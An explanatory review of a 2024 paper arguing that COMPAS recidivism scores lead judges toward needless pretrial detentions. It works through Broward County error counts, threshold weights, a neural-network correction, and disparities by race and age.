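# "Code is Law": Engel, Linhardt and Schubert on COMPAS and the risk of recidivism

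## What a judge must decide before trial and what COMPAS reports

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk assessment tool that courts, jails and probation offices in the United States use to rank people by their risk of recidivism, or committing a new crime. Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it in the late 1990s. It became widely known in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with the new charges filed against them over the next two years.

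*Code is law* (Engel, Linhardt and Schubert, 2024) uses ProPublica's data to criticize COMPAS on different grounds from ProPublica's. Engel and colleagues argue that a judge who took the score at face value would detain far more harmless people than they would release dangerous ones, and that the judge could not tell this from the score. They think legislators and courts, not a software company, should decide how many needless detentions are justified to prevent one crime. Engel is a legal scholar at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods in Bonn, where Schubert also works. Linhardt belongs to the machine learning group at the Technical University of Berlin and to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, as Engel and colleagues clarified in an April 2024 correction. The journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* accepted the article in December 2023 and put it online early in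 2024. The article appears with its final page numbers in the June 2025 issue.

All of the results in "Code is Law" are about a hypothetical judge who detains everyone at or above a given COMPAS score. Engel, Linhardt and Schubert pick the score and calculate how many of the judge's decisions would have turned out wrong. The paper doesn't analyze what any real judge did, although its subtitle is "how COMPAS affects the way the judiciary handles the risk of recidivism".

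### The decision

For federal cases, the rules are in section 3142 of title 18, part of the United States Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024). The judge starts from release on a promise to return. If that would not reasonably assure the defendant's appearance in court, or would endanger somebody, the judge adds the least restrictive conditions that would do the job, such as a curfew or a ban on contacting the alleged victim. Detention comes last. The judge may order it only after a hearing, and only on finding that "no condition or combination of conditions" will reasonably assure both the defendant's appearance and the safety of other people. (For some serious charges Congress turned this around, so that the judge presumes detention and the defendant has to rebut the presumption.)

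The facts behind a finding of danger must be supported by "clear and convincing evidence", a middle standard weaker than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Citing a 1984 Supreme Court case, Engel and colleagues explain it as meaning "highly and substantially more likely to be true than untrue". They leave aside the risk of flight, which is a separate ground for detention.

Unlike most court decisions, this one depends on something that hasn't happened yet. A trial determines whether the defendant committed the crime, but at the detention hearing the judge must predict what the defendant will do over the coming months. The judge has only the past to go on: the charge, the strength of the evidence, the criminal record, family ties and employment. Some of these are decent predictors on average, but none is certain, so even a careful judge will get some decisions wrong. The prospect of a better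 forecast makes a statistical tool appealing.

Broward County judges, however, apply Florida law, so the federal standard did not govern the people in the dataset. Under the 2003 Florida statute, quoted by the appeal court in *McClellan v. State*, a court may order detention if it finds a "substantial probability" that one of several listed circumstances exists. One of those circumstances is a threat of harm to the community. For that, the 2017 text on the Florida House of Representatives site requires a current charge of a dangerous crime, a substantial probability that the defendant committed it, facts showing disregard for the community's safety, and no release conditions that would protect people from physical harm. Judges of the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2024) confirmed that the legislature had chosen "substantial probability" as the level of proof. So when Engel and colleagues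 write that detaining people on COMPAS scores "arguably" violates the clear and convincing test, they are applying a federal standard to Florida data. The comparison is reasonable as an illustration, but it doesn't show that a Broward judge who relied on the score would have broken Florida law.

### Four ways it can turn out

In an invented example, 40 of 100 defendants would commit a new crime if released. Someone has sorted all 100 by apparent risk into a bottom group of 40, a middle group of 30 and a top group of 30. The sorting is useful but imperfect. In the bottom group, 8 people would reoffend, compared with 12 in the middle group and 20 in the top group.

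Each decision can end in one of four ways. Detaining someone who would have reoffended is a true positive, and detaining someone who would not have is a false positive. Releasing someone who then reoffends is a false negative, and releasing someone who stays out of trouble is a true negative. The judge can detain only the top group, or the middle group as well:

| Judge detains | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | Correct decisions |
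|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Top 60 | 32 | 28 | 8 | 32 | 64 |

Detaining the middle group prevents 12 people from reoffending but locks up 18 who were no danger. Releasing the group spares those 18 but lets the 12 reoffend. With people sorted this way, moving the line can't reduce both errors at once, because every group contains people of both kinds and the judge can't tell them apart. Better information could reduce both, and Engel and colleagues try to get some from the same data by retraining the predictions. But once the predictions use all the available information, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other.

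Which row is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Maximising accuracy means choosing the row with more correct decisions, which treats a needless detention and a mistaken release as equally bad. If a mistaken release is twice as bad, the weighted total of mistakes is 10 + 2 × 20 = 50 for the first row and 28 + 2 × 8 = 44 for the second, so the second policy is better even though it is less accurate.

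Suppose a mistaken release is *w* times as bad as a needless detention, and a defendant has a probability *p* of reoffending. The expected harm is *w* × *p* from releasing the defendant and 1 − *p* from detaining them, so detention does less expected harm when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *w*). If *w* is 1, the threshold is 50%, which is the policy that maximises accuracy. If *w* is 2, the threshold is 33%. Reading "clear and convincing" as a 75% chance implies that *w* is one third, so a needless detention is three times as bad as a mistaken release. This is a loose reading, because the statute gives no number and the standard attaches to facts. On that reading, even the most accurate policy detains too readily for federal law.

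This is why Engel and colleagues insist that the legal system can't avoid choosing a weight, since even choosing accuracy sets the weight at one. They also don't think anyone can derive the right number. After a mistaken release, a victim may be killed, injured or lose property. A needless detention can make the defendant lose a job or a family and start them on a criminal career. People don't agree on how much each of these harms should count, and some would deny that one person's freedom may be traded against another's safety at all.

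### From raw score to "medium risk"

The Bureau of Justice Assistance, an office of the US Justice Department, says a full COMPAS assessment has 137 items, includes an interview and takes an hour. The software turns the answers into many separate scales, and the one that matters here is general recidivism. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), that scale is based mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. The software combines these into a raw score, which ranged from −2.84 to 1.87 in Northpointe's national comparison sample of 7,381 people.

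A raw score such as −0.3 is hard to interpret on its own, so the software converts it into a decile score. Northpointe ranked the raw scores of a comparison group, which it calls a norm group, and divided the ranking into ten roughly equal parts. A decile score of 1 places a defendant in the lowest tenth of that group, and a 10 in the highest. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In the national sample the fourth decile ends at −0.4, so a raw score of −0.5 becomes a 4, which is low, while −0.3 becomes a 5, which is medium.

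The decile score is therefore a rank, and Northpointe warns in the guide that users can interpret it only relative to the norm group. If that group is unusually violent, a low score on the violence scale need not mean a low risk of violence. Each agency chooses one of eight norm groups, defined by sex (men or women) and setting (prison and parole, jail, probation, or a composite). Wisconsin's corrections department had used the composite group for all its assessments until a draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, reopened the question of which group to use for its population.

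A COMPAS score ranks people by risk, so an 8 does not mean an 80% risk. New York's criminal justice agency, DCJS, checked the scores of people on probation against their later arrests and found that police rearrested 9.1% of those with a score of 1 and 64.1% of those with a score of 10. By band, the rates were 16.9% for low, 32.7% for medium and 53.8% for high. Rearrest was more common in the higher bands, but nearly half of the people in the high band had no new arrest. At the medium band's 32.7%, the formula above justifies detention only for someone who thinks a mistaken release is more than twice as bad as a needless detention. These were probationers and the outcome was any rearrest, so the figures don't transfer directly to defendants awaiting trial, but they suggest that a judge can't infer the probability of rearrest from a label like "medium".

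Because COMPAS scores are rankings, about 60% of defendants will score 5 or higher (medium or high risk) if they resemble the norm group, whatever their actual rate of reoffending. In the example above, 40 of the 100 defendants would reoffend, but a judge who detained everyone rated medium or high would detain 60. At least 20 of those detentions would be needless, even if the ranking were perfect.

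Northpointe does not tell judges to detain everyone above a particular score. In the 2015 edition of the manual, which Engel and colleagues cite, the company leaves it to the user to decide what level of risk is a problem. For people in the high band it suggests "(extended) supervision", not detention. In the 2012 guide, Northpointe also tells staff that the scales identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, and that it expects them to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases. Engel and colleagues therefore chose the threshold for detention themselves. When they count errors, they label a threshold of 4 "medium" and one of 7 "high", which is one step lower than the manual's bands, though they give those bands correctly elsewhere in the paper. Under the manual's bands, a judge who detained everyone labelled medium or higher would use a threshold of 5.

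Engel and colleagues study the general recidivism scale, which Northpointe built to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. The judge, however, wants to know about the time until trial. Northpointe has a separate pretrial scale for that purpose, which predicts missed court dates and new felony arrests during release. It is much shorter, with 12 items that take ten minutes, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance.

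### Who uses it

Engel and colleagues write that judges in several states, including New York, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, California and Florida, receive COMPAS predictions. A complete list is hard to obtain. When Stanford Law School (2019) asked where the pretrial scale was used, equivant answered that two California counties used it but that its contracts forbade naming them.

Agencies' own publications on COMPAS mostly concern people already under supervision or in custody. In 2026 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department still had an order for its COMPAS team online, which describes the tool as an aid to placement, supervision and case management. San Diego County was training probation staff on it in 2023–24. New York's former probation agency, DPCA, called its version "primarily a supervision tool" in guidance to local departments. Broward County fits the paper better, because staff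 there gave the questionnaire to most defendants when booking them into jail, as ProPublica's journalists explain in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. These sources don't show how many judges consult a COMPAS score when deciding on detention today. The scores from 2013 and 2014 also come from an older instrument than the revised, shorter version, COMPAS-R Core, that equivant now promotes in *Behind-the-Scenes*.

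### The complaints so far, and the new one

COMPAS had been criticized for years by the time Engel and colleagues wrote. The best-known criticism came from ProPublica, which concluded that the tool wrongly rates black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The company, equivant, rejects that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. Other critics focused on age, since young defendants get higher scores and the black defendants in the data are younger on average. Others criticized the tool's performance. Engel and colleagues cite work that puts its accuracy as low as 68%, and a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid in which untrained people predicted recidivism about as well, although later researchers found that this holds only under comparable conditions. Many also objected that defendants cannot inspect the proprietary formula, and that the private company selling it to courts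 has conflicts of interest.

The philosopher Pruss (2021) observed that most of the worry about the values built into such tools had been about fairness between groups. Engel and colleagues accept the earlier criticisms but say there is a deeper problem. A tool could treat black and white, young and old defendants exactly alike and still lead a judge to detain too many defendants in every group. They call this anti-defendant bias, meaning that a judge who takes the score at face value will make more needless detentions than mistaken releases. To their knowledge, they are the first to show it in COMPAS.

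"Bias" is a strong word for this. A ranking has no ratio of errors until someone sets a cutoff, and Northpointe leaves the cutoff to the user. A defender of the tool could blame any excess of needless detentions on whoever set the cutoff too low. Engel and colleagues reply that a judge who sees a 5 and the word "medium" cannot know how many needless detentions come with setting the cutoff there.

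## How to count the errors at each score, and what the counts show

To find out whether the score or the cutoff is at fault, researchers have to count the errors at each possible cutoff. This requires data on people whose COMPAS score and outcome are both known. Engel and colleagues had data on 5,759 such people, all from ProPublica's Broward County records.

### The defendants and what happened to them

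ProPublica published its raw data and its analysis, but not the code that turned the data into the analysis. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, wrote their own code for this step to work out parts of the secret COMPAS formula. They started with the 18,610 people who received scores in 2013 and 2014 and, like ProPublica, kept only the 11,757 whom staff had assessed before trial. To study recidivism, they kept only people with two full years of later records. Engel and colleagues asked them for the rebuilt data and combined it with ProPublica's.

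The rebuilding matters because ProPublica's own two-year file overstates recidivism. ProPublica stopped collecting criminal records on 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have two years of follow-up. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) found 998 people in the file who were screened after 1 April 2014, all of whom had reoffended. ProPublica had kept anyone with either two years of follow-up or a new offence, so it included people screened after that date only if they reoffended. When Barenstein dropped these 998 people, the recidivism rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%.

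This flaw would have made COMPAS look better than it is on the question Engel and colleagues ask. The extra reoffenders don't change the number of false positives, but they raise the apparent reoffending rate among defendants with high scores. In ProPublica's file, 39% of defendants with a score of 5 or more had no new offence, compared with 48% in Barenstein's corrected file.

The sample of 5,759 seems to avoid the problem. Rudin and colleagues applied the two-year rule to everyone, and Barenstein thought they might have avoided the mistake, though they never mention it. The recidivism rate also suggests this. In the part of the sample that Engel and colleagues used to count errors, 35.7% reoffended, which is close to the corrected rate and far from the inflated one.

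"Reoffended" here means that prosecutors filed a new charge within two years. Engel and colleagues leave out traffic tickets, minor ordinance violations, missed court dates and charges for crimes older than the screening. The judge has to decide something narrower, whether the person would commit a sufficiently serious crime before trial. Much of the two years may fall after the trial, and a petty misdemeanour counts as much as a robbery. Counting only serious crimes committed before trial would therefore raise the number of needless detentions and lower the number of mistaken releases.

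Other gaps in the records have the opposite effect. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, a survey of the datasets that fairness researchers use, that the COMPAS labels record re-arrest rather than re-offence, so they depend partly on where and whom the police choose to watch. Someone who reoffends without getting caught is recorded as not having reoffended. The same may happen to someone who reoffends outside Broward County, since the county's database may not contain the charge.

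It is also unclear when the two years begin. In their footnotes, Engel and colleagues write that the period starts around the time of arrest for people who got bail, and on release from custody for people who did not. They warn that jail may have deterred or educated some of the second group, who might have reoffended had the judge released them immediately. But their own list of variables defines recidivism as a new charge within two years of the *screening*, as do Rudin and colleagues. If the counts use that definition, months in jail count as months without crime, and some of the false positives are people who had little chance to reoffend. Fabris and colleagues note that the dataset doesn't clearly indicate whom the courts held before trial, so it would be hard to say how many.

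Engel and colleagues used 3,239 defendants to train their neural networks, 1,080 to tune them and 1,440 for the final test. They counted the errors of the original COMPAS scores on the same 1,440, to allow a direct comparison. Of these, 514 reoffended and 926 did not.

### Why the deciles are not the ones judges saw

The dataset includes each defendant's actual decile score, but Engel and colleagues didn't use it because they didn't know which norm group each score was based on. When they plotted raw scores against deciles, the deciles overlapped at the edges. In one range, the same raw score could correspond to a decile score of 3, 4 or 5. So two defendants with equal raw scores could fall on different sides of a threshold only because staff had compared them with different norm groups.

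So Engel and colleagues built new deciles by ranking the raw scores in their training data and cutting the ranking into ten equal groups. This makes Broward's own defendants the norm group for everybody. Where a cut fell between people with the same raw score, they moved the tied people into the lower group. This made the groups slightly unequal, but Engel and colleagues say the effect on group size is negligible.

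This solves the overlap, but a rebuilt 5 is not the same as a 5 on a Broward defendant's report. By construction, about 60% of defendants get a rebuilt score of 5 or more. On the original scores, 43% do (2,694 of the 6,216 people in Barenstein's corrected file). Whatever norm groups the county used, they evidently had higher raw scores than its own pretrial defendants, so rebuilding the deciles moved many people up. Engel and colleagues don't discuss this, though it makes a large difference to the results.

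### The counts

The article graphs the errors at every threshold but gives exact numbers for only two. The other cells in this table follow by subtraction from the 514 people who reoffended and the 926 who did not. The last row shows the results for a judge who ignores the score and releases everybody.

| Judge detains | False positives | False negatives | True positives | True negatives | Correct decisions |
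|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt score 4 or more | 577 | 73 | 441 | 349 | 55% |
| Rebuilt score 7 or more | 239 | 275 | 239 | 687 | 64% |
| Nobody | 0 | 514 | 0 | 926 | 64% |

At a threshold of 4, the judge detains 1,018 people, 57% of whom would not have reoffended. There are almost eight needless detentions for every mistaken release. Engel and colleagues write that the judge would needlessly jail "about a third" of all defendants, but the correct figure is 577 out of 1,440, or 40%. At a threshold of 7, the two errors are nearly equal in number. Accuracy is highest at 9, where the judge detains only the highest-scoring fifth of defendants.

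Engel and colleagues start "medium" one step too low, so the article's most striking figure is based on a judge who also detains defendants in the upper part of the low band.

The count at a threshold of 7 is oddly low. The judge detains 239 + 239 = 478 people, or 33% of the sample of 1,440. Scores 7 to 10 cover four of ten roughly equal groups, so the share should be about 40%, or 576 people. Random variation would seldom produce a gap that large in a sample of this size, and at a threshold of 4 the share is 71%, very close to the expected 70%. The article doesn't explain the discrepancy. Engel and colleagues released their code, and a repeat of the audit would best start by recounting the errors at 7.

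With the original scores in Barenstein's corrected file, a judge who detained everyone labelled medium or high would make 1,282 needless detentions and 841 mistaken releases. The errors still fall more often on defendants, but the ratio is about three to two instead of eight to one. Some of the difference comes from setting the cutoff at 5 instead of 4, and most of the rest comes from the rebuilt deciles. Three to two is the better estimate for a judge in Broward County who took the printed label at face value.

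### Is the score biased, or the cutoff?

Detention does less expected harm than release when the risk *p* is above 1/(1 + *w*), where a mistaken release is *w* times as bad as a needless detention. Conversely, a policy of detaining everyone whose risk is at least *p* is right for someone who thinks a mistaken release is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a needless detention.

Applying it requires a probability for each score. In their appendix, Engel and colleagues calculate one by applying the logistic function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), to the raw score *x* at the edge of each rebuilt decile. For example, the third decile ends at a raw score of −1.2, which gives a risk of 23.1%. A judge with a threshold of 4 therefore detains people whose risk is as low as 23.1%.

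| Threshold | Lowest risk among those detained | How many times as bad a mistaken release must be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.1% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 28.3% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 33.4% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 38.5% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 44.3% | 1.3 |
| 9 | 50.5% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 59.1% | 0.7 |

The weights in the last column follow from the risks in the appendix, though Engel and colleagues do not calculate them. The weights are only as accurate as the conversion from raw scores to risk. If that conversion is sound, the score is well calibrated, meaning about 30% of the people with a 30% risk reoffend, and likewise for other risks.

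The counts at a threshold of 4 allow a rough check of the conversion. If everyone in a decile had the risk at the middle of its range, about 44% of the people at 4 or above would reoffend, and about 15% of the people below. In the test set, the figures are 43% and 17%. The conversion looks about right, though this isn't proof, because errors in neighbouring deciles could cancel out.

In that case, accuracy peaking at 9 is not suspicious. The most accurate policy is to detain the people whose risk is above 50%, and in Broward County only the top two deciles are above that level. An unbiased risk score would give the same peak. Engel and colleagues write that, by the standard of accuracy, a judge who relies on COMPAS with any threshold below 9 is biased against defendants. That is true, but the bias comes from the choice of threshold. A judge who picks 4 is acting as though a mistaken release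 were more than three times as bad as a needless detention, and many people would agree with that weighting.

The article also switches between two tests of bias that can disagree. One is whether false positives (needless detentions) outnumber false negatives (mistaken releases), and the other is whether the threshold is below the most accurate one. If the counts at 7 are right, a judge who uses that threshold makes slightly more mistaken releases than needless detentions, and so leans towards defendants by the first test but against them by the second. A threshold of 9 is neutral by the second test, but the risks in the appendix imply roughly 100 needless detentions and 330 mistaken releases, so it strongly favours defendants by the first.

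The same table strengthens another of the article's complaints. Even if "clear and convincing" is read loosely, as a 75% chance, no threshold is high enough for federal law. A judge who detained only people who scored 10 would still detain some whose risk was 59%.

### The simulations

Engel and colleagues consider the objection that the bias is simply mechanical, since a more cautious judge will inevitably detain more harmless people. They concede that "at a very high level" it is, but reply that the size of the bias depends on how risk is distributed among the people the police arrest.

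To show this, Engel, Linhardt and Schubert simulated three populations of 10,000 people. In the first, every level of risk from 0 to 100% is equally common (a uniform distribution). In the second, risk follows a bell curve around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. In the third, it follows a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 5, so most people have a low risk, a few have a high risk, and the average is 29%. They then drew at random whether each simulated person reoffended, using that person's risk as the probability, and counted the errors at thresholds from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points.

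The simulated judge knows everyone's true risk, so no prediction could be better calibrated. There are still many false positives whenever the threshold is low. They never outnumber the true positives in the uniform population, but they do at low thresholds in the third population, as in the COMPAS data. Engel and colleagues conclude that the tilt toward false positives is so strong in Broward County because most defendants there have a fairly low risk.

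The conclusion is right, but the simulations are an awkward way to get there. The horizontal axis of the graphs reads "decile score", as it does in the graph of the real data, yet the simulated thresholds are levels of risk and the real ones are ranks. A 4 in the simulation means a 40% risk, while a rebuilt 4 in Broward County starts at 23%. The difference matters, as one can see by working out the error rates for the three distributions under both kinds of threshold:

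| Population | Detain at 30% risk or more: false positives / false negatives | Detain the riskiest 70%: false positives / false negatives | Lowest risk in the riskiest 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% / 5% | 25% / 5% | 30% |
| Bell curve | 37% / 3% | 28% / 8% | 40% |
| Mostly low risk | 24% / 10% | 45% / 3% | 18% |

If the threshold is a fixed level of risk, the mostly low-risk population has the least lopsided errors of the three, with a little over two false positives for each false negative, because the judge releases most of the low-risk people. This population looks bad only when one compares false positives with true positives, as Engel and colleagues do here. If the threshold is a fixed rank, the mostly low-risk population is the worst by either comparison, with about thirteen false positives for each false negative. The real counts at a threshold of 4, where the judge detains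 71% of defendants, are similarly lopsided, with 40% false positives and 5% false negatives.

A defendant's rank can hide the risk of reoffending. Two counties might each use their own defendants as the norm group, with the typical defendant having a 50% risk of reoffending in the first and a 25% risk in the second. A defendant in the middle of the ranking would get the same score and label in both, though the one in the first county is twice as likely to reoffend. A judge who held the same view in both counties of how bad each error is, and applied the same threshold, could be far too harsh in one of them without any way of noticing.

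The reply succeeds here. Judges do choose the threshold, but they need to know the risk at that score to choose sensibly, and the decile score doesn't show that risk. Northpointe could fix much of this without changing any predictions by printing next to each score the share of local defendants with that score who reoffended. In Broward County, a judge looking at a rebuilt score of 4 would then see that about three in four defendants with that score had no new charge within two years.

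## How the authors retrained the predictions, and what that gained

Engel and colleagues trained neural networks to replace COMPAS's predictions, rather than adding information to its scores. They call this a correction and use it to argue that courts do not have to accept COMPAS's errors.

### One network for each threshold

Engel and colleagues trained a separate network for each threshold from 1 to 10. Each network receives about 30 facts about a defendant, such as age, sex, marital status and counts of earlier arrests, charges and prison terms. It also receives the decision of a judge who follows COMPAS, coded as 1 if the defendant's rebuilt decile score is at or above the threshold and 0 if it is below. Engel and colleagues left out the variables for ethnicity because Northpointe says COMPAS doesn't use them.

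The networks estimate the chance that a COMPAS-based decision is wrong, rather than predicting reoffending directly. In training, the target is 1 if the decision turned out wrong, in either direction, and 0 if it turned out right. If the estimated chance of error for a new defendant is above 50%, the correction reverses the decision. Engel and colleagues don't spell out this last step, but it is the obvious way to get from predicted errors to what they call "a prediction that maximizes accuracy".

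Each network has four fully connected layers of 28 units, and training minimises the squared difference between the output and the target. Squared error is suitable because the output that minimises it on average is the probability of an error. Although small by current standards, each network has roughly 3,000 adjustable weights, about one for every defendant in the training data.

### Why the threshold stops mattering

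For example, a defendant with a rebuilt score of 5 and a 30% chance of reoffending would go free whether the threshold is 4 or 7. With a threshold of 4, the COMPAS-based decision is to detain, but that decision has a 70% chance of being wrong, so the correction reverses it. With a threshold of 7, the COMPAS-based decision is to release, and it stands because it has only a 30% chance of being wrong.

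The same holds for every defendant. Let *q* be the chance that a defendant reoffends, given everything the network receives. A decision to detain is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so the correction reverses it when *q* is below one half. A decision to release is wrong with probability *q*, so the correction reverses it when *q* is above one half. Correcting the predicted errors of COMPAS therefore leads to the same decisions as predicting reoffending afresh and detaining everyone whose risk is above 50%.

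The threshold now matters only for what it tells the network about a defendant's COMPAS score. Knowing that someone scored at least 7 might add something to what their record shows. At a threshold of 1, every defendant meets the threshold, so COMPAS adds no information and the network uses the record alone. Engel and colleagues report that the results are nearly the same across thresholds, which suggests that knowing whether a defendant meets the threshold adds little to the record.

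So a judge who picks 4 out of concern for victims and a judge who picks 9 out of concern for defendants would detain nearly the same people. Engel and colleagues consider this a virtue, since a procedure that maximises accuracy should give the same answer wherever it starts. But they also complain that software decides for the judge how to weigh the two errors, and their correction does this too. It weights the errors equally and removes the only control the judge had. They acknowledge that putting accuracy first is itself a normative choice.

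### What it gained

Averaged over the thresholds, the correction releases 761 of the 926 people who did not reoffend (82.18%) and detains 201 of the 514 who did (39.11%). That makes 962 correct decisions out of 1,440, or 66.8%. Engel and colleagues describe this as more than two thirds; exactly two thirds would be 960.

| Policy | False positives | False negatives | Total errors | Total if a mistaken release counts double |
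|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everybody | 0 | 514 | 514 | 1,028 |
| Detain at a rebuilt score of 4 or more | 577 | 73 | 650 | 723 |
| Detain at a rebuilt score of 7 or more | 239 | 275 | 514 | 789 |
| Correction (average) | 165 | 313 | 478 | 791 |

A judge who released everybody would be right 64.3% of the time, so the correction adds 36 correct decisions, or 2.5 percentage points. It detains 366 people, of whom 201 reoffended and 165 did not. If a coin toss decided whether each of those 366 reoffended, a result at least that far from an even split would occur about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that the correction beats releasing everyone, even on its own measure. The correction would also fail the "clear and convincing" test on the loose 75% reading, since only 55% of the people it detains reoffended.

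A tougher comparison is with COMPAS at its most accurate threshold, 9. Based on the error counts estimated earlier, about 70% of decisions would then be correct, a higher share than with the correction. That estimate could be a few points off, because it depends on the top two deciles being as risky as the appendix implies. Still, the correction may gain nothing over setting the COMPAS threshold at 9.

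Some gain from retraining is plausible. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves that rescaling a score cannot make it better at separating reoffenders from others if everyone stays in the same order. The correction can change the order because it uses facts about each defendant as well as the score. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, trained a model of violent reoffending on Broward data. It gave a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, also beat COMPAS on Broward data, using models simple enough for a judge to read. In their two-year predictions, no method was consistently best and simple linear models sometimes did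 better than complex ones, so there is little reason to think the task needs a neural network.

According to the abstract, the correction "slightly" increases the risk of releasing people who commit new crimes. That word is fair when the comparison is with a threshold of 7, where the correction leads to 74 fewer needless detentions and 38 more mistaken releases. Removing the anti-defendant bias at a threshold of 4 increases the risk much more. There are 412 fewer needless detentions, but mistaken releases rise by 240, from 73 to 313, and the share of reoffenders who go free rises from 14% to 61%.

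Whether the correction is an improvement depends on how one weighs mistaken releases against needless detentions. Someone who thinks a mistaken release is more than 1.7 times as bad as a needless detention (412 divided by 240) should prefer the uncorrected decisions at a threshold of 4. A judge who chose that threshold deliberately was acting as though a mistaken release were 3.3 times as bad, so the correction makes things worse by that judge's own standard.

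### Race

ProPublica's case against COMPAS rested on error rates, reported in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Among people who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants had a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, 47.7% of white defendants had a low-risk label, compared with 28.0% of black defendants. Northpointe replied that similar proportions of the black and white defendants labelled high risk went on to reoffend, so the label meant the same thing for both. Both sides' figures were correct. An imperfect score generally can't have both equal error rates and equal reoffending rates among people labelled high risk when one group reoffends more often than the other in the data.

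The documentation of Responsibly, a software toolkit for checking algorithms for bias, has figures that show why. In ProPublica's file, which overstates recidivism, 52% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, or 1.10 and 0.64 reoffenders for every non-reoffender. If a label of medium or high risk caught the same share of reoffenders in each group and was right equally often, each group would have the same number of false alarms per reoffender. The false positive rate would then be 1.10/0.64, or 1.7, times as high for black defendants. The actual rates were 42% for black and 22% for white defendants, a ratio of 1.9, so most of the gap follows from the difference in recorded reoffending.

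For the same reason, retraining for accuracy doesn't close the gap. Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a model that did not use race, and they applied a single cutoff to detain the riskiest 30% of defendants. That cutoff would still have detained 32% of the black defendants who did not reoffend violently and 14% of the white ones. More black defendants had high estimated risks, partly because more of them had prior arrests.

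Engel and colleagues also found that, with the COMPAS-based decisions, the false positive rate is higher for black defendants at every threshold, and white defendants who reoffend are more likely to benefit from a mistaken release. The correction reduces errors in both groups, but the gap remains. Engel and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they aimed for accuracy, not racial equality.

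Researchers still disagree about how much of the gap to blame on the software. ProPublica also ran a regression and found that black defendants got higher scores even after accounting for age and criminal record. Rudin and colleagues objected that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the score, which the data contradict. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most after accounting for age and criminal history. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, used causal methods and found instead that race itself raises the scores and that models like COMPAS amplify the bias already in the data. Nobody outside the company can check either conclusion against the formula.

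Cofone and Khern-am-nuai point out that the records reflect arrests, so accuracy measured against them depends partly on how well a model predicts policing. Engel and colleagues trained their networks to match those records. If police in Broward County arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, the corrected predictions reproduce that disparity, and reproducing it counts as accuracy.

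### Age

Black defendants in this data are younger than white defendants, at 29.5 years old on average compared with 35.2. Rudin and colleagues showed how much this matters with a deliberately crude rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Even this rule had a false positive rate about ten percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones.

Engel and colleagues compared four age brackets: up to 21, 22 to 30, 31 to 40, and over 40. With the COMPAS-based decisions, the younger the bracket, the larger the share of non-reoffenders who are jailed and the smaller the share of reoffenders who are released. For thresholds below 8, the correction narrows these differences. The two younger brackets end up close to each other, as do the two older ones, especially in their false positive rates. Defendants under about 30 are still at a disadvantage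 compared with older ones. One would expect this from any accurate predictor, since younger defendants reoffend more often.

### What the networks lacked

All of the data comes from one county, and the networks had only part of the information COMPAS uses. According to Rudin and colleagues, the public records cover all four items on the criminal involvement scale but none of the twelve on work and education or the ten on substance abuse. Engel and colleagues say the missing answers don't seem to be an important limitation, because the correction performs well without them. That assessment is generous, since the correction gained only 36 decisions over releasing everybody, and the missing answers might have helped.

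Another county couldn't safely use these networks either. Wang and colleagues trained models on data from Broward County and from Kentucky, and found that the models generally did worse when used in the other place. Engel and colleagues accept that a correction needs local data, and note that equivant itself tells users to validate COMPAS locally.

Engel, Linhardt and Schubert present the correction as a proof of concept. They explicitly do not claim that it is preferable, since a legislature may have good reasons not to maximise accuracy. They want COMPAS to offer such an option, with the weights disclosed.

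### Building in a chosen weight

Their description of how to do this would confuse a programmer. They talk about setting a ratio of false positives to "precision". They equate false positives with "recall" and define precision as the fraction of all decisions that are correct. In standard usage, recall is the share of actual reoffenders whom the tool flags, precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the fraction of correct decisions is called accuracy. The distinction matters here because the correction has a recall of 39%, a precision of 55% and an accuracy of 67%.

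They also suggest that a legislature could accept x% more false positives (needless detentions) if that cuts false negatives (mistaken releases) by at least y%. Percentages are a poor unit for this because the same percentages would stand for different numbers of people at every threshold. At a threshold of 4, 1% of the false positives is about six people, while 1% of the false negatives is less than one.

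Stating the weight per person is simpler. If a legislature decides that one mistaken release is as bad as two needless detentions, the cutoff is a one-third risk of reoffending. The correction would then reverse a release when its chance of being wrong is above one third, and a detention only when its chance of being wrong is above two thirds. A defendant with a 30% risk would still go free, but one with a 40% risk, whom the published version releases, would stay in jail. Counting every reoffender twice during training would have the same effect.

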